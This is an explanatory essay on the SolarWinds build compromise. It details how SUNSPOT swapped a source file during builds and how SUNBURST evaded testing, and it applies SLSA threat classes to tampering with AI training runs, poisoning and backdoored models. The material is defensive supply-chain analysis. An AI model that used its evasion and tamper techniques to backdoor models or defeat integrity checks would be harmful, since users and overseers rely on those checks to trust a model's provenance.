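# The SolarWinds build compromise as a model for attacks on AI training runs

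## What a build step is, and why a training run counts as one

Between March and June 2020 SolarWinds, an American maker of network-monitoring software, released updates that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker. Intruders had inserted it by altering the build step, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they never modified the source code repository and injected the backdoor only into builds of one product, the Orion Platform. The updates carried the company's valid signature. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and the company estimates that the intruders used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of them.

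A training run is much like a build step. It takes in code, data and settings and produces a model, a file of numbers that other people use without having watched the run. Someone who altered the run itself could, in principle, change the model without touching any of the reviewed code or approved datasets. Whether the defenses that software companies adopted after SolarWinds would catch this depends on how closely a training run resembles an ordinary build.

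### How source code becomes a signed file

Programmers write source code as text and keep it in a source control system, a database that stores every version of every file and records who changed what. Many teams also require a second person to approve each change. These records and approvals are good evidence about the source code but weaker evidence about the program on a customer's machine, because customers don't run the source code directly.

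Users run the output of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. It translates whatever text is on the disk when it reads the file, and it cannot check that text against what the developers approved. Large companies usually compile on a build server, which fetches the source, collects the outside libraries the program needs, runs the compiler and packages the output for signing. This procedure is called a build, and the file it produces is called an artifact. For most software, securely tracing an artifact back to its source is hard or impossible, according to SLSA's *Supply chain threats*. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades how well a build resists tampering.

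Hashes and signatures protect the artifact once it exists. A hash function H takes a file of any size and returns a short string; the common SHA-256 function returns 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people who compute the same value can take it that they hold the same file. A signature adds an identity. The publisher keeps a secret key and hands out a matching public key. In Sigstore, an open-source signing framework that *Sentry* (2025) describes, the software hashes the content to a short digest and then signs the digest:

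signature = Sign(secret key, H(file))

The customer hashes the file they received and uses the public key to check the hash against the signature. If the check passes, the holder of the secret key signed this exact file and nobody has changed it since. The check cannot detect changes made before the file was signed.

In the Orion case, the tampering happened before the software was signed. The intruders' malware on the build server, SUNSPOT, swapped one source file before the compiler read it and restored the original afterwards, according to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*. The infected library was probably signed because signing comes near the end of a build, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. The intruders did not need to steal a signing key. The security company FireEye accurately described the backdoored file as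 a digitally signed SolarWinds component. SolarWinds revoked the signing certificate on March 8, 2021, according to its *FAQ*, about three months after the attack became public.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes integrity claims, which tie a file to its digest and to the identity that attests to it, from provenance claims, which state which process produced the file. The Orion signature was an integrity claim, and it was true. Anyone who took it as proof that the file was built from clean source mistook it for a provenance claim.

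### A training run in the same terms

In a post on AI supply chain security, Google (2023) described training as a build because it transforms input data into output data, and the training data as a dependency because the build uses it along the way. The comparison fits the mechanics of training fairly well.

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, and training is the search for good values. Write θ for all the weights together. The run begins from starting weights θ₀, which are random numbers for a new model and an existing checkpoint for an adapted one. At step t the program draws a batch of examples Bₜ from the data, runs the network on them and computes the loss L, a single number for how badly the network did. For a language model the loss is high when the network gave low probability to the words that actually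 came next. The program then computes the gradient ∇L, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Last, it moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here η, the learning rate, is one of the settings. Most large runs use a more elaborate rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, and for this reason a checkpoint often holds the optimizer's state as well as the weights. The program repeats the step a great many times and saves checkpoints as it goes. Put as single functions, the two processes look like this:

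artifact = Compile(source code, libraries, compiler options)

checkpoint = Train(code, data, settings, starting weights, random numbers)

The random numbers decide such things as the order in which the run goes through the data.

Neither line shows the software underneath, which is also an input. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) trace the dependencies of a large training job's checkpoint through the job's container image (a packaged operating environment), a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, the NCCL library that synchronizes gradients between processors, and the GPU driver. They also measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects covering everything from data collection to model serving. It declares 4,664 direct dependencies, pulls in 11,508 packages and comes to roughly 392 million lines of code. Only part of that is training software,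 but that part is still more than any team will review by eye.

Training is a loop in which each step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so a change at one step carries into all the later ones. An intruder on a training cluster could therefore have weeks to make a change, whereas SUNSPOT had to act in the short time before the compiler read a particular file.

Developers often modify the checkpoint from a training run before people use it. They may fine-tune it on a smaller dataset, sometimes by training a small adapter that works properly only with the exact base checkpoint it was trained on. They may also distill it into a smaller model trained to imitate its outputs, or merge several checkpoints by averaging their weights without further training. Before deployment, they may quantize it, storing the weights at lower precision, and convert it to another file format. Each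 of these is a build step with an earlier checkpoint among its dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus note that format conversion typically gives identical output from identical input, while fine-tuning does not. They add that a quantized model commonly keeps the original's name although its numerical behavior has changed, so the name does not necessarily tell a user which file they have.

| Software build | Training run |
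|---|---|
| Source code | Training code and the definition of the pipeline |
| Outside libraries | Frameworks, datasets, an earlier checkpoint |
| Compiler options | Settings such as the learning rate |
| Build server | GPU cluster and the software that schedules its jobs |
| Compilation | Repeated steps of loss, gradient and update |
| Usually no counterpart | Random numbers |
| Program library or installer | Checkpoint |
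| Package registry | Model hub such as Hugging Face |

Training data is the loosest fit in the table. In ordinary software, the source code determines most of what the program does. A model's behavior depends much more on its training data than on its training code, which is a reason to treat the data as source code. But nobody reads a training set the way a reviewer reads code, and much of it comes from outside the company, as libraries do, so it also resembles a dependency. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, classes training data as roughly a subset of the dependencies. That puts data poisoning in a different class of attack from tampering with the run.

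### Where an attacker can get in

Those classes come from SLSA, which sorts attacks by where the attacker enters. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* defines a source threat as a change to the source code that does not reflect the producer's intent. A dependency threat brings in bad behavior through outside software that the artifact needs. A build threat adds behavior to the artifact without changing its source code, or makes the build use a source, dependency or process that the producer did not intend. In the slides for their paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues redraw the SLSA diagram for models.

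| Point of entry | In software | Known software case | In models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | Submit unauthorized change | SushiSwap | Submit unauthorized change |
| B (source) | Compromise source repo | PHP | Compromise source repo |
| C (source) | Build from modified source | Webmin | Train from modified source |
| D (dependency) | Use compromised dependency | event-stream | Use compromised dependency |
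| E (build) | Compromise build process | SolarWinds | Compromise training process |
| F (build) | Upload modified package | CodeCov | Upload modified model |
| G (build) | Compromise package registry | Research on package mirrors | Compromise model hub |
| H (build) | Use compromised package | Browserify typosquatting | Use compromised model |

Five of the eight labels change, each by a word or two. (The letters are less stable than the labels. A later version of SLSA's *Supply chain threats* runs from A to I and renames most entries, though SolarWinds is still the example at E.)

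SolarWinds belongs under E, even though the intruders got the compiler to work from a modified source file, which resembles C. The difference is whether an honest record of the build would have revealed the attack. In the Webmin case, an example of C, the attacker made the build infrastructure use files that did not match source control, and a record of the sources actually used would have let customers detect it. Under E, SLSA lists a case much closer to SUNSPOT, in which a malicious build waits for another build on the same machine and swaps its source files, but the second build's record still lists the good ones. The same distinction applies to training. If someone launches a run from an altered copy of the training code, a proper log will list the altered copy, but if someone changes the batches or the weights in memory during the run, the log can still list the approved code and data.

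For models, the evidence at E is thin. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that researchers have studied compromised training data extensively and the other points of entry much less. Their paper cites only one documented case of a real training process being compromised. According to press reports from October 2024, the Chinese company ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with training. The case shows that an insider can reach a run, but not that anyone has yet planted a backdoor this way.

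The ICML paper develops signing further than any other remedy, and the method carries over to models without much trouble. The team hashed and signed the files of Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about 2.3 terabytes, in 32 minutes on one large machine. Such a signature protects against a swapped upload or a compromised hub, at F and G. The paper concedes that it doesn't show users how the model was made. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes the same gap on model hubs, where nothing indicates that an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended.

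The rest of the checking therefore depends on a record of the process. Google argued that SLSA needs no special extension for machine learning because training is a build, though it granted that the standard needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that the integrity mechanisms of ordinary software do not transfer to AI systems. Both sides accept the comparison with a build, but they disagree about what a checker can do with the output.

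### Two tests of an artifact

Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and container images, from trained ones, such as checkpoints. With a symbolic artifact, people can work out the behavior by inspecting the contents or by regenerating them from source. That suggests two tests for any artifact:

- **The reading test.** Can a checker inspect the output and tell what it does?
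- **The repeat test.** Can a checker run the process again from the declared inputs and get the same output?

A compiled program does reasonably well on the reading test. Microsoft analysts opened the infected Orion library and found the whole backdoor in one class, with 13 subclasses and 16 methods. CrowdStrike compared code recovered from the finished library with the source that SUNSPOT had injected and found them nearly identical. These analyses came about nine months after the first infected release, so being able to read the code helps only if somebody looks. On the repeat test, building the clean source again on a clean machine would have produced a file without the backdoor. If the build process reliably produces the same bits from the same inputs, comparing the two files' hashes is enough to expose the tampering without anyone having to understand the code.

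A checkpoint seems harder to verify than a compiled program, both by inspecting it and by repeating the run. Google states that inspecting a model is insufficient to determine whether someone has injected bad behavior, and likens the task to reverse engineering an executable in search of malware. Inspecting a model is harder than that comparison suggests, because reverse engineering worked on Orion, and no tool yet does for a file of weights what a decompiler does for a program. Repeating the run is also unreliable, since Cesarano and Monperrus report that two runs of the same procedure on the same infrastructure produce different weights. One cause is that computers round when they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and GPUs do not always add in the same order. These small differences compound over millions of steps. Hashes can therefore differ even when nobody has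 tampered with either run, so a mismatch is not proof of an attack. Cesarano and Monperrus call this variation inherent to training, but it seems safer to call it a result of common practice, because software can in principle keep the order of operations constant.

The tests also catch different attacks. Repeating a run on poisoned data will reproduce the poison, and only reading could find it. Both tests depend on access. Orion's customers had the file but not the source, so only SolarWinds could repeat the build. People who use a model over the internet usually have neither the checkpoint nor the inputs to the run.

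## How the intruders altered the Orion build

### From first access to disclosure

The earliest known date of the intrusion moved back as the investigation went on. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, a post from January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity that the company's forensic teams had found by then to September 2019. Krebs on Security (2021) gives the day as September 4. In May 2021, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had stolen credentials and had been studying its development environment, internal systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, so they were inside by about January 2019.

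How the intruders got in is less clear. SolarWinds thought the most likely routes were a previously unknown flaw in outside software, password guessing, or phishing, and it ruled out a known flaw that it had left unpatched. TechTarget reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued the company in 2023, alleged that the earliest confirmed access came through a weakness in SolarWinds's VPN, which lets staff reach the internal network from outside. According to CRN's *SEC*, an engineer had warned about the VPN in June 2018. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but the attack on the build probably depended less on the route in than on the months of study that followed. CrowdStrike concludes that the intruders understood the Orion build chain before they developed SUNSPOT.

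The intruders tested their method before the main attack. The October 2019 release of Orion contained changes that seem to have been made only to test whether inserted code would reach the finished product. Microsoft describes them as empty classes, which are named containers for code with nothing inside. SolarWinds shipped that release, so the test covered the whole route from build server to customer. It also carried little risk, since a developer who noticed an empty class would probably have taken it for clutter. In CSIS's interview *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became SolarWinds' chief executive in January 2021, says the intruders did some of their testing on older releases, which fewer developers look at.

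The copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike analyzed has a build timestamp of February 20, 2020. SolarWinds says the real injections began that day and calls the tool an updated version, so an earlier version presumably did the October trial. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one infected library to March 24. Customers began receiving the backdoor in late March. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) estimates that the intruders then spent about a month choosing victims and preparing their tools, and that hands-on attacks most likely started as early as May. In June the intruders, still undetected, removed the backdoor code from the build environment.

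FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own systems, told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020, and published its findings the next day. On December 14, about fourteen months after the trial release, SolarWinds told investors that the flaw came from its build system, in a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020).

### Who received the backdoor, and who was behind it

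SolarWinds also gave the first figures in the December filing, saying that it had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an affected version (quoted in Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*). The company later estimated that fewer than 100 customers had been hacked. That figure is much smaller partly because some customers never installed what they had downloaded, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact anyone.

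The intruders' own choices accounted for the rest of the difference. On a connected server, the backdoor looked up an internet address that contained an encoded form of the victim's domain name, and the intruders' server replied. The reply could keep the backdoor passive, activate it or disable it permanently (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020, *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*). The intruders could therefore put the backdoor on thousands of networks and enter only the ones they wanted. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of these lookups, so the estimate is reasonable evidence of the scale but not an exact count.

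In February 2021, a White House official gave a slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the introduction to the CSIS interview. The two counts may not cover the same victims, because SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through SUNBURST and the wider campaign seems to have used other routes too. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that around 30 percent of victims had no ties to SolarWinds' products.

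In April 2021 the US and UK governments attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). In January 2021 CrowdStrike had declined to attribute it to any known group. FireEye first tracked the intruders under its own label, which it merged in May 2022 with APT29, the security industry's name for a group that both governments tie to the SVR.

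### What SUNSPOT did during a build

CrowdStrike analyzed a SolarWinds build server and worked out how SUNSPOT operated. The tool acted in this order:

1. A scheduled task, a Windows feature that launches programs at set moments, started SUNSPOT whenever the server booted.
2. SUNSPOT gave itself a debugging privilege, which it needed in order to read the memory of other programs.
3. Every second, it searched the running programs for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that runs a build and calls the compiler.
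4. When it found MSBuild, it read that program's command line from memory and looked for the folder path of the Orion project.
5. If the path was there, it hashed the source file InventoryManager.cs and the altered version that it carried, and compared both results with stored values.
6. If both matched, it made a backup of the original and put the altered version in its place under the same name.
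7. When MSBuild had finished, it restored the original and deleted the backup.

SUNSPOT did nothing to the build between the last two steps. The compiler processed the altered file like any other and built the backdoor into an otherwise ordinary Orion library.

Most of the precautions guarded against a failed build. A build error would have led developers to investigate the server, where they might have found a source file that did not match their own. SUNSPOT checked the hash of the original file because the intruders had written their replacement for one particular version of InventoryManager.cs. If SolarWinds had since changed the file, the replacement might no longer have worked with the code around it, but the hashes would have differed and SUNSPOT would have left the file alone. SUNSPOT stored the replacement in encrypted form and checked its hash too, because a decryption error would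 have given the compiler a corrupted file.

This caution meant that SUNSPOT could inject the backdoor only while InventoryManager.cs stayed exactly as the intruders expected. Any routine edit to that file would have stopped the injections until they prepared a new version. Microsoft suggests that the added code may have escaped notice for months partly because it looked normal, especially if SolarWinds seldom updated the library. A file that rarely changed would therefore have helped the intruders both keep injecting the backdoor and avoid detection.

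The intruders could also stop SUNSPOT safely by setting a signal on the server that made it finish any injection under way and then exit. Killing it halfway through a swap might have left the source files half altered and broken the build.

SUNSPOT checked every second so that it could replace the file before the compiler read it. Restoring the original too early could have given the compiler the clean file, while leaving the altered one in place would have exposed it to anyone who later looked at the folder or compared it with the repository. SUNSPOT also read the command line, which let it limit the tampering to Orion. A build server may compile many products, and each unnecessary change would have added another chance of causing an error or leaving a trace. SolarWinds has not found SUNBURST in any of its more than 70 other products.

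The intruders took other steps to hide SUNSPOT and its changes to the code. Compilers print warnings about code that is legal but looks like a mistake, and an unfamiliar warning in the build log could have led a developer to the new lines. The intruders therefore added instructions that turned warnings off before their code and back on after it. These instructions also marked the edits, but only someone reading the altered file would have seen them. SUNSPOT ran under a name that resembled a Windows program. It kept an encrypted log, disguised as a file from the common server software VMware, and recorded most errors in it by number. CrowdStrike lists 23 such errors, from a failure to read MSBuild's memory to a failure to restore the original file.

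Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated that the attack would have taken about 1,000 engineers, according to the host of the CSIS interview. That figure covers the whole attack and is probably a poor guide to what the build tampering required. SUNSPOT's basic task was to watch for one program and replace one file. The hard part was learning the build process well enough to do this for four months without breaking the build.

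### Why the checks missed it

Source review could not have caught the backdoor, because reviewers approve changes to the repository and the intruders made none there. The altered file existed only on the build server's disk, and only while a build ran. Automated scanners that search source code for dangerous patterns would also have missed the backdoor if SolarWinds ran them on the repository. Comparing the server's files with the repository after the build would have found nothing either, because SUNSPOT had by then restored the original file.

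A compiler checks that code follows the rules of the language and that its parts fit together. The backdoor, almost 4,000 lines long, passed both checks, so the developers could conclude from a successful build only that the files on the disk were valid code.

Developers test whether a product does what it should, and Orion still did. The intruders started the backdoor from a routine that Orion runs periodically, but in a separate thread, which runs alongside the main program, so the routine's own work continued as before. The code that launched the backdoor also discarded any error it raised, so a fault there would not have shown up as a fault in Orion.

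Tests for unwanted behavior would also have had trouble catching the backdoor, because it stayed inactive where developers would run them. It did nothing until the library had been on the disk for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days, whereas developers usually test a build soon after making it. It stopped if the computer did not belong to an organization's Windows domain, or if the domain's name contained "test" or "solarwinds" or matched one of several development and lab names, which Eckels and colleagues suspect were SolarWinds' own internal domains. It also stopped if certain analysis tools were running, or if it could not look up one of SolarWinds' internet addresses, so a lab cut off from the internet would have seen no suspicious traffic.

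Pearce (2021), an analyst at Los Alamos National Laboratory, judges in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* that many of these conditions were probably meant to avoid detection by SolarWinds' developers. This inference from the code is strong because few people other than the developers would have been running Orion on a SolarWinds domain. To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have had to imitate a real customer's network for two weeks without knowing there was anything to wait for. Testers face the same difficulty with a model backdoor that appears only on a chosen input.

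SolarWinds signed whatever the build produced, including the backdoor. Ramakrishna says in the interview that the build systems had no way to detect a change made in so narrow a window. To catch the substitution, a signing service would have needed independent evidence of what the approved source should produce.

Customers had even less evidence of the tampering. The update appeared routine, and its description listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements," according to WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*. Suspicion alone was not enough to expose the tampering either. In a January 2021 post, SolarWinds disclosed two earlier support cases that it thought might have involved SUNBURST. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The cause of the second case, in November 2020, was not found either.

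### What made the attack possible

The attack relied on features of the build process that have little to do with compilers. One was that the build server stayed in service from one build to the next. SUNSPOT had to be running before a build began, so the intruders launched it with a startup task, which is useful only on a machine that keeps its disk when it restarts. They could install the tool once and let it act on every suitable build. They also had enough control over the server for SUNSPOT to obtain the debugging privilege, which it needed to tell an Orion build from any other.

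The intruders also exploited the gap between the file that developers reviewed and the file that the compiler read. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which an attacker changes something after someone checks it and before a program uses it. At SolarWinds, developers reviewed the code in the repository, but the build server did not verify at compile time that its copy still matched. SUNSPOT did run a check of this kind, hashing InventoryManager.cs immediately before each swap to confirm that it was the expected version.

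SolarWinds signed the library after the tampering, so its valid signature covered the backdoor along with the rest of the file. If someone had removed the malicious code before the library reached a customer, the signature would no longer have matched, and the cleaned copy would have failed the check.

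## How SolarWinds rebuilt its build system, and what would have stopped the attack

### Three phases of repair

SolarWinds first addressed the weakness that SUNSPOT had exploited, which was that the compiler could read a different source file from the one developers had approved. On January 25, 2021, six weeks after the attack became public, the company released version 2020.2.4 of the Orion Platform with a new check in its build process. According to SolarWinds' 2021 white paper, *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*, the company now built the software twice, traced the compiled files back to their source files, and compared the hashes of those source files with the hashes of the files in source control.

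SolarWinds does not explain how it did the tracing. One likely method uses the debugging file that Microsoft's C# compiler can write alongside a program, which lists a hash of each source file the compiler read. After an injection, that list would still have contained the hash of the altered InventoryManager.cs, even though SUNSPOT had restored the original file.

In the second phase, which ended in July 2021, SolarWinds recreated its build environment in Amazon's cloud and added security controls. The third phase was a new design, the Next-Generation Build System. SolarWinds produced the first products with it in the second half of 2021 and planned to move others to it during 2022. The white paper is SolarWinds' own account of the design and does not report any test in which someone attacked the finished system.

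### Who controls the checks

SolarWinds first considered two commercial build services, CircleCI and GitHub Actions. Both run each job in its own temporary container. But in both, developers define every action in a build through configuration files in the source repository, so anyone with a developer's access could turn off a security check by editing those files. SolarWinds had more than 500 engineers and did not want its security to depend on every one of them leaving the checks alone. It adopted what it calls the Golden Rule, under which developers have fine control over what they build but no control over how the company validates and secures it.

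To enforce the rule, the company built its own service on Tekton, an open-source build framework from Google and IBM. The design follows four principles. The system creates machines on demand and destroys them once they finish a task, so intruders have no long-lived server to occupy. The same inputs should always produce identical output, bit for bit. Several copies of the system build each artifact in parallel so the company can compare the results. The system also records every step and signs the record.

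Developers work with the standard pipeline, which runs the build definitions in their repositories. It signs a record of each step and stores that record in a database that does not allow later changes. A separate validation pipeline repeats the build. It has no connection to the internet and receives its jobs through a message queue. Almost nobody has access to it, and only operations staff can interact with it, through channels that the company audits.

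The validation pipeline signs its own records and sends them to the same database. SolarWinds can then look up any version of the source code and see whether both pipelines produced the same artifacts from it. The company calls a matching result a consensus-attested build. SolarWinds says on its website that it verifies these records before releasing any software.

A third pipeline runs security scans on proposed code changes. SolarWinds also keeps its own store of outside libraries, and software for release may use only libraries from that store. SolarWinds learned to do this from the 2021 compromise of Codecov, a code-testing tool that many other companies used in their builds. For each build, the system generates a list of components, which SolarWinds uses to check that no library has changed its code while keeping the same version number. These measures deal with bad source code and bad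 dependencies, neither of which was involved in SUNSPOT.

### Files that would not match

Comparing two builds by their hashes works only if clean builds of the same source code produce identical files, and many build tools prevent this. If a tool writes the current time into its output, builds made at 12:01 and 12:02 will have different hashes. The hashes alone cannot show whether a timestamp or a backdoor caused the difference.

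SolarWinds could reproduce Java archives (JAR files, which hold a program's compiled code) bit for bit by using an option in its Java build tool, Maven, that strips out timestamps and other varying data. It could not do the same for Microsoft installers (MSI files), the packages that customers receive. Database Performance Analyzer consists of Java archives inside a Microsoft installer. SolarWinds recorded the hashes of both but relied on the archives for the comparison, reasoning that they contain all the code that runs.

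Comparing the archives instead of the installers would have been enough to catch a backdoor like SUNBURST, which sat in one library inside a larger package. But it leaves the packaging step less well protected. A Microsoft installer can carry scripts and small programs that run during installation, often with high privileges. Adding a malicious one would not change any of the archives, and it would not stand out in the installers' hashes, which differ between the two pipelines anyway.

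The example also comes from a different kind of software than the intruders attacked. MSBuild compiled Orion, and in 2021 SolarWinds said Microsoft was still working on an option to make MSBuild's output fully deterministic. Checking source hashes was therefore probably more useful for Orion at first, because it doesn't require two identical outputs. According to its website, SolarWinds has since changed its compilation processes across all its products, but the site doesn't list which products' builds now match bit for bit.

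### Isolated, hermetic and reproducible builds

SLSA gives exact definitions for several of the properties that SolarWinds was aiming at. In version 1.2 of SLSA, a build is isolated if it runs free of unintended outside influence. The platform that runs it must guarantee five things:

- A build cannot reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance records.
- Two builds that run at the same time cannot influence each other, for instance by altering each other's memory.
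- A build cannot leave anything behind that affects a later one, so every build gets a new, ephemeral environment.
- A build cannot put false entries into a cache, a store of earlier results that other builds reuse.
- The platform offers no way to influence a build remotely unless the provenance record lists every such interaction.

An isolated build may still download files from the internet, because the definition permits any outside influence that the build itself asks for.

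A hermetic build may not have stopped the attack. The early draft of SLSA's *Requirements* defines a build as hermetic if its developers declare every step, source and dependency in advance through immutable references, and the steps then run without network access. An immutable reference always points to the same file and should include the file's hash. Cutting off the network helps keep the inputs fixed, because the build cannot download undeclared files.

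A build is reproducible if running it again on the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output. The definition does not mention hardware, which seldom affects what a compiler produces. SLSA calls a build "verified reproducible" if two or more independent platforms have run it and got matching results. A reproducible build offers no protection against tampering unless someone repeats it and compares the results.

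These properties do not imply one another. A hermetic build that writes the time into its output is not reproducible, and a reproducible build may run on an old server that also runs other jobs. Even if Orion's build had been hermetic and reproducible, SUNSPOT could still have swapped the file, and neither property would have revealed the swap by itself.

### What happened to SLSA's top level

The early draft had four levels. It required ephemeral and isolated builds at levels 3 and 4, and hermetic builds only at level 4. At level 4, teams also had to try to make their builds reproducible and explain why if they could not.

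Version 1.0 dropped the fourth level. SLSA's maintainers explained that hermetic builds and some other requirements were likely to change in ways that would break existing implementations, and that they preferred to release something smaller and stable. The current version, 1.2, has these build levels above zero:

| Level | Main requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A provenance record exists | Against mistakes |
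| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform is hardened and isolates builds | Against tampering during the build |

None of these levels requires a hermetic or reproducible build. Hermetic builds would require substantial changes to the build platform and to each build. Verified reproduction is difficult for companies that keep their source code secret, because they must either share the code with several outside builders or run several independent build systems themselves. The specification considers the second option likely to be prohibitively expensive, but SolarWinds chose it. SLSA's *Future directions* lists hermetic and reproducible builds among requirements that "may or may not" become part of a new L4.

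Some of the old top level is now coming back. In late November 2026, the working draft of SLSA's *Future directions* no longer listed L4 among its ideas for later versions, and the draft's catalog of threats already included a requirement for L4. The draft requires an L4 platform to ensure that the provenance record lists every dependency the build used. The platform could do this by fetching all the files before the build starts or by intercepting the build's network traffic. Fetching everything first would come close to a hermetic build, but intercepting traffic would still allow downloads during the build. Reproducibility has returned as an optional label, SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED. A verifier may apply it only to an artifact with provenance from at least two independently operated platforms that the verifier trusts.

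### Each control against SUNSPOT

The table shows how each control, used alone, would have affected SUNSPOT as the intruders wrote it. Some would have prevented the injection, and others would have exposed it only afterwards.

| Control | Effect on SUNSPOT | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the finished file | None | |
| Honest record of the source version that the server fetched | None | |
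| Security scans of the repository | None | |
| No network access during the build | None on the file swap | |
| Walls between one build and another | Little, since SUNSPOT was not a build | How the intruders reached the server |
| New machine for every build | Removes the installed copy | A clean machine image |
| Source hashes checked only at download | None | |
| Source files locked, or checked as the compiler reads them | Prevents the swap | Intruders cannot override the lock or the check |
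| Hashes of the compiled source files compared with the repository | Exposes the altered file | The build machine reports the hashes honestly |
| Second independent build, with outputs compared | Exposes the altered library | A clean second system and a clean comparison |

Signature checks did not stop the attack, because the infected library had a valid signature. *One Signed Answer* (2026), a post from the Kubernetes project, which makes widely used software for running containers, describes the same limit. A signature on one of the project's container images shows that the image went through the official release process, but not how it was built or from which source.

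A provenance record naming the repository and version the Orion server fetched would have been accurate but would have missed the swap, which happened after the fetch. To expose the swap, the record would have needed hashes of the files the compiler read, which is roughly what SolarWinds began to compare in January 2021.

Disconnecting the server during a build would not have helped either, because SUNSPOT carried the altered file with it and needed nothing from outside. SUNBURST did contact the intruders over the internet, but from customers' networks. A server with no outside connection at any time, like SolarWinds' validation pipeline, would have made it harder for the intruders to install SUNSPOT and to return with a new version whenever a developer edited InventoryManager.cs. A hermetic build does not necessarily provide this protection, because it only has to block the network while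 the build steps run.

New machines created from a clean image would have hindered the intruders more, because those machines would have lacked the scheduled task that started SUNSPOT at every boot. The intruders could have responded by infecting the image, so that every new machine had SUNSPOT installed. SLSA's working draft addresses this in a new Build Environment track. According to SLSA's *Tracks*, platforms that follow the track will produce provenance for their machine images and compare each machine's state at boot with known good values.

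Isolating builds from each other is a weaker defense, even though SLSA uses a very similar file swap to justify it. In SLSA's example, the attacker is another build on the same machine, and giving each build its own virtual machine solves the problem. SUNSPOT, however, ran with administrative privileges on the server. If the intruders had the same privileges on the system that creates the virtual machines, they could have accessed any of them.

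When a build system checks the hashes of fixed inputs, it also has to make sure that the compiler reads the bytes that were checked. SUNSPOT replaced the source file only after MSBuild had started, so a server that verified every hash at download would have found them all correct. The build system could give the compiler a copy of the source code that no other program can change, or hash each file as the compiler opens it. Either measure would have defeated SUNSPOT, which worked by replacing an ordinary file on disk.

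A second build on a separate system would have exposed the tampering even if nobody knew how it worked. If SUNSPOT had infected only the first system, the hashes of the two libraries would have differed. The mismatch would not have shown which library had been altered, but investigators could have compared the two files and found the extra code. They might have had this warning in October 2019, about five months before customers began to receive the backdoor, because the empty classes in the trial release would also have changed the hash.

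Detecting tampering by comparing builds requires clean builds to match, and clean Orion builds probably would not have matched in 2019. Ordinary timestamps in the output would have triggered an alert on every release, and staff would soon have learned to ignore the alerts. SolarWinds would first have had to remove the harmless differences or use a comparison that excluded them.

### If the intruders also controlled the checks

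The intruders studied SolarWinds for months before they wrote SUNSPOT, so they would probably have planned around any control they found. The controls listed in the table as having no effect would still have had none. The more favorable verdicts hold only if the intruders could not reach some part of the system.

The source hash check is the easiest to defeat if everything happens on one machine. An intruder who controls the build server could let the compiler read the altered file and then write the original file's hash into the debugging file. A lock on the source files has the same weakness, since someone with full control of the server could remove the lock or change the source code in the compiler's memory. Both controls work much better if a separate system enforces them, which may be why SolarWinds decided to build twice in the first phase.

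Intruders would have to tamper with both pipelines in the same way to get past the second build, or tamper with the database of results or the step that blocks a release after a mismatch. How much harder it is to compromise both pipelines than one depends on how different they are. Suppose intruders have a one in ten chance of taking over any single build system. If the two systems are fully independent, the chance of taking over both is one in a hundred, but if both have the same flaw and the intruders can reach it in both, the chance stays close to one in ten.

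SLSA's specification describes how one attacker could compromise every rebuilder if they all run the same pipeline software and a malicious build request can exploit a flaw in it. This risk applies to SolarWinds' pipelines because both run on Tekton, and the company chose to rely on how easily Tekton can be deployed in multiple identical environments. The validation pipeline has no internet access, but it accepts build jobs through the message queue, which could carry a malicious request. SolarWinds has therefore separated access to the two pipelines much more thoroughly than it has separated their software.

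Some attacks would get past even two fully independent systems. If both fetch a poisoned library from the company's internal store, or use the same compromised compiler, they will produce the same infected file and the hashes will match. A match shows that both systems did the same thing with the same inputs, so the inputs need separate checks.

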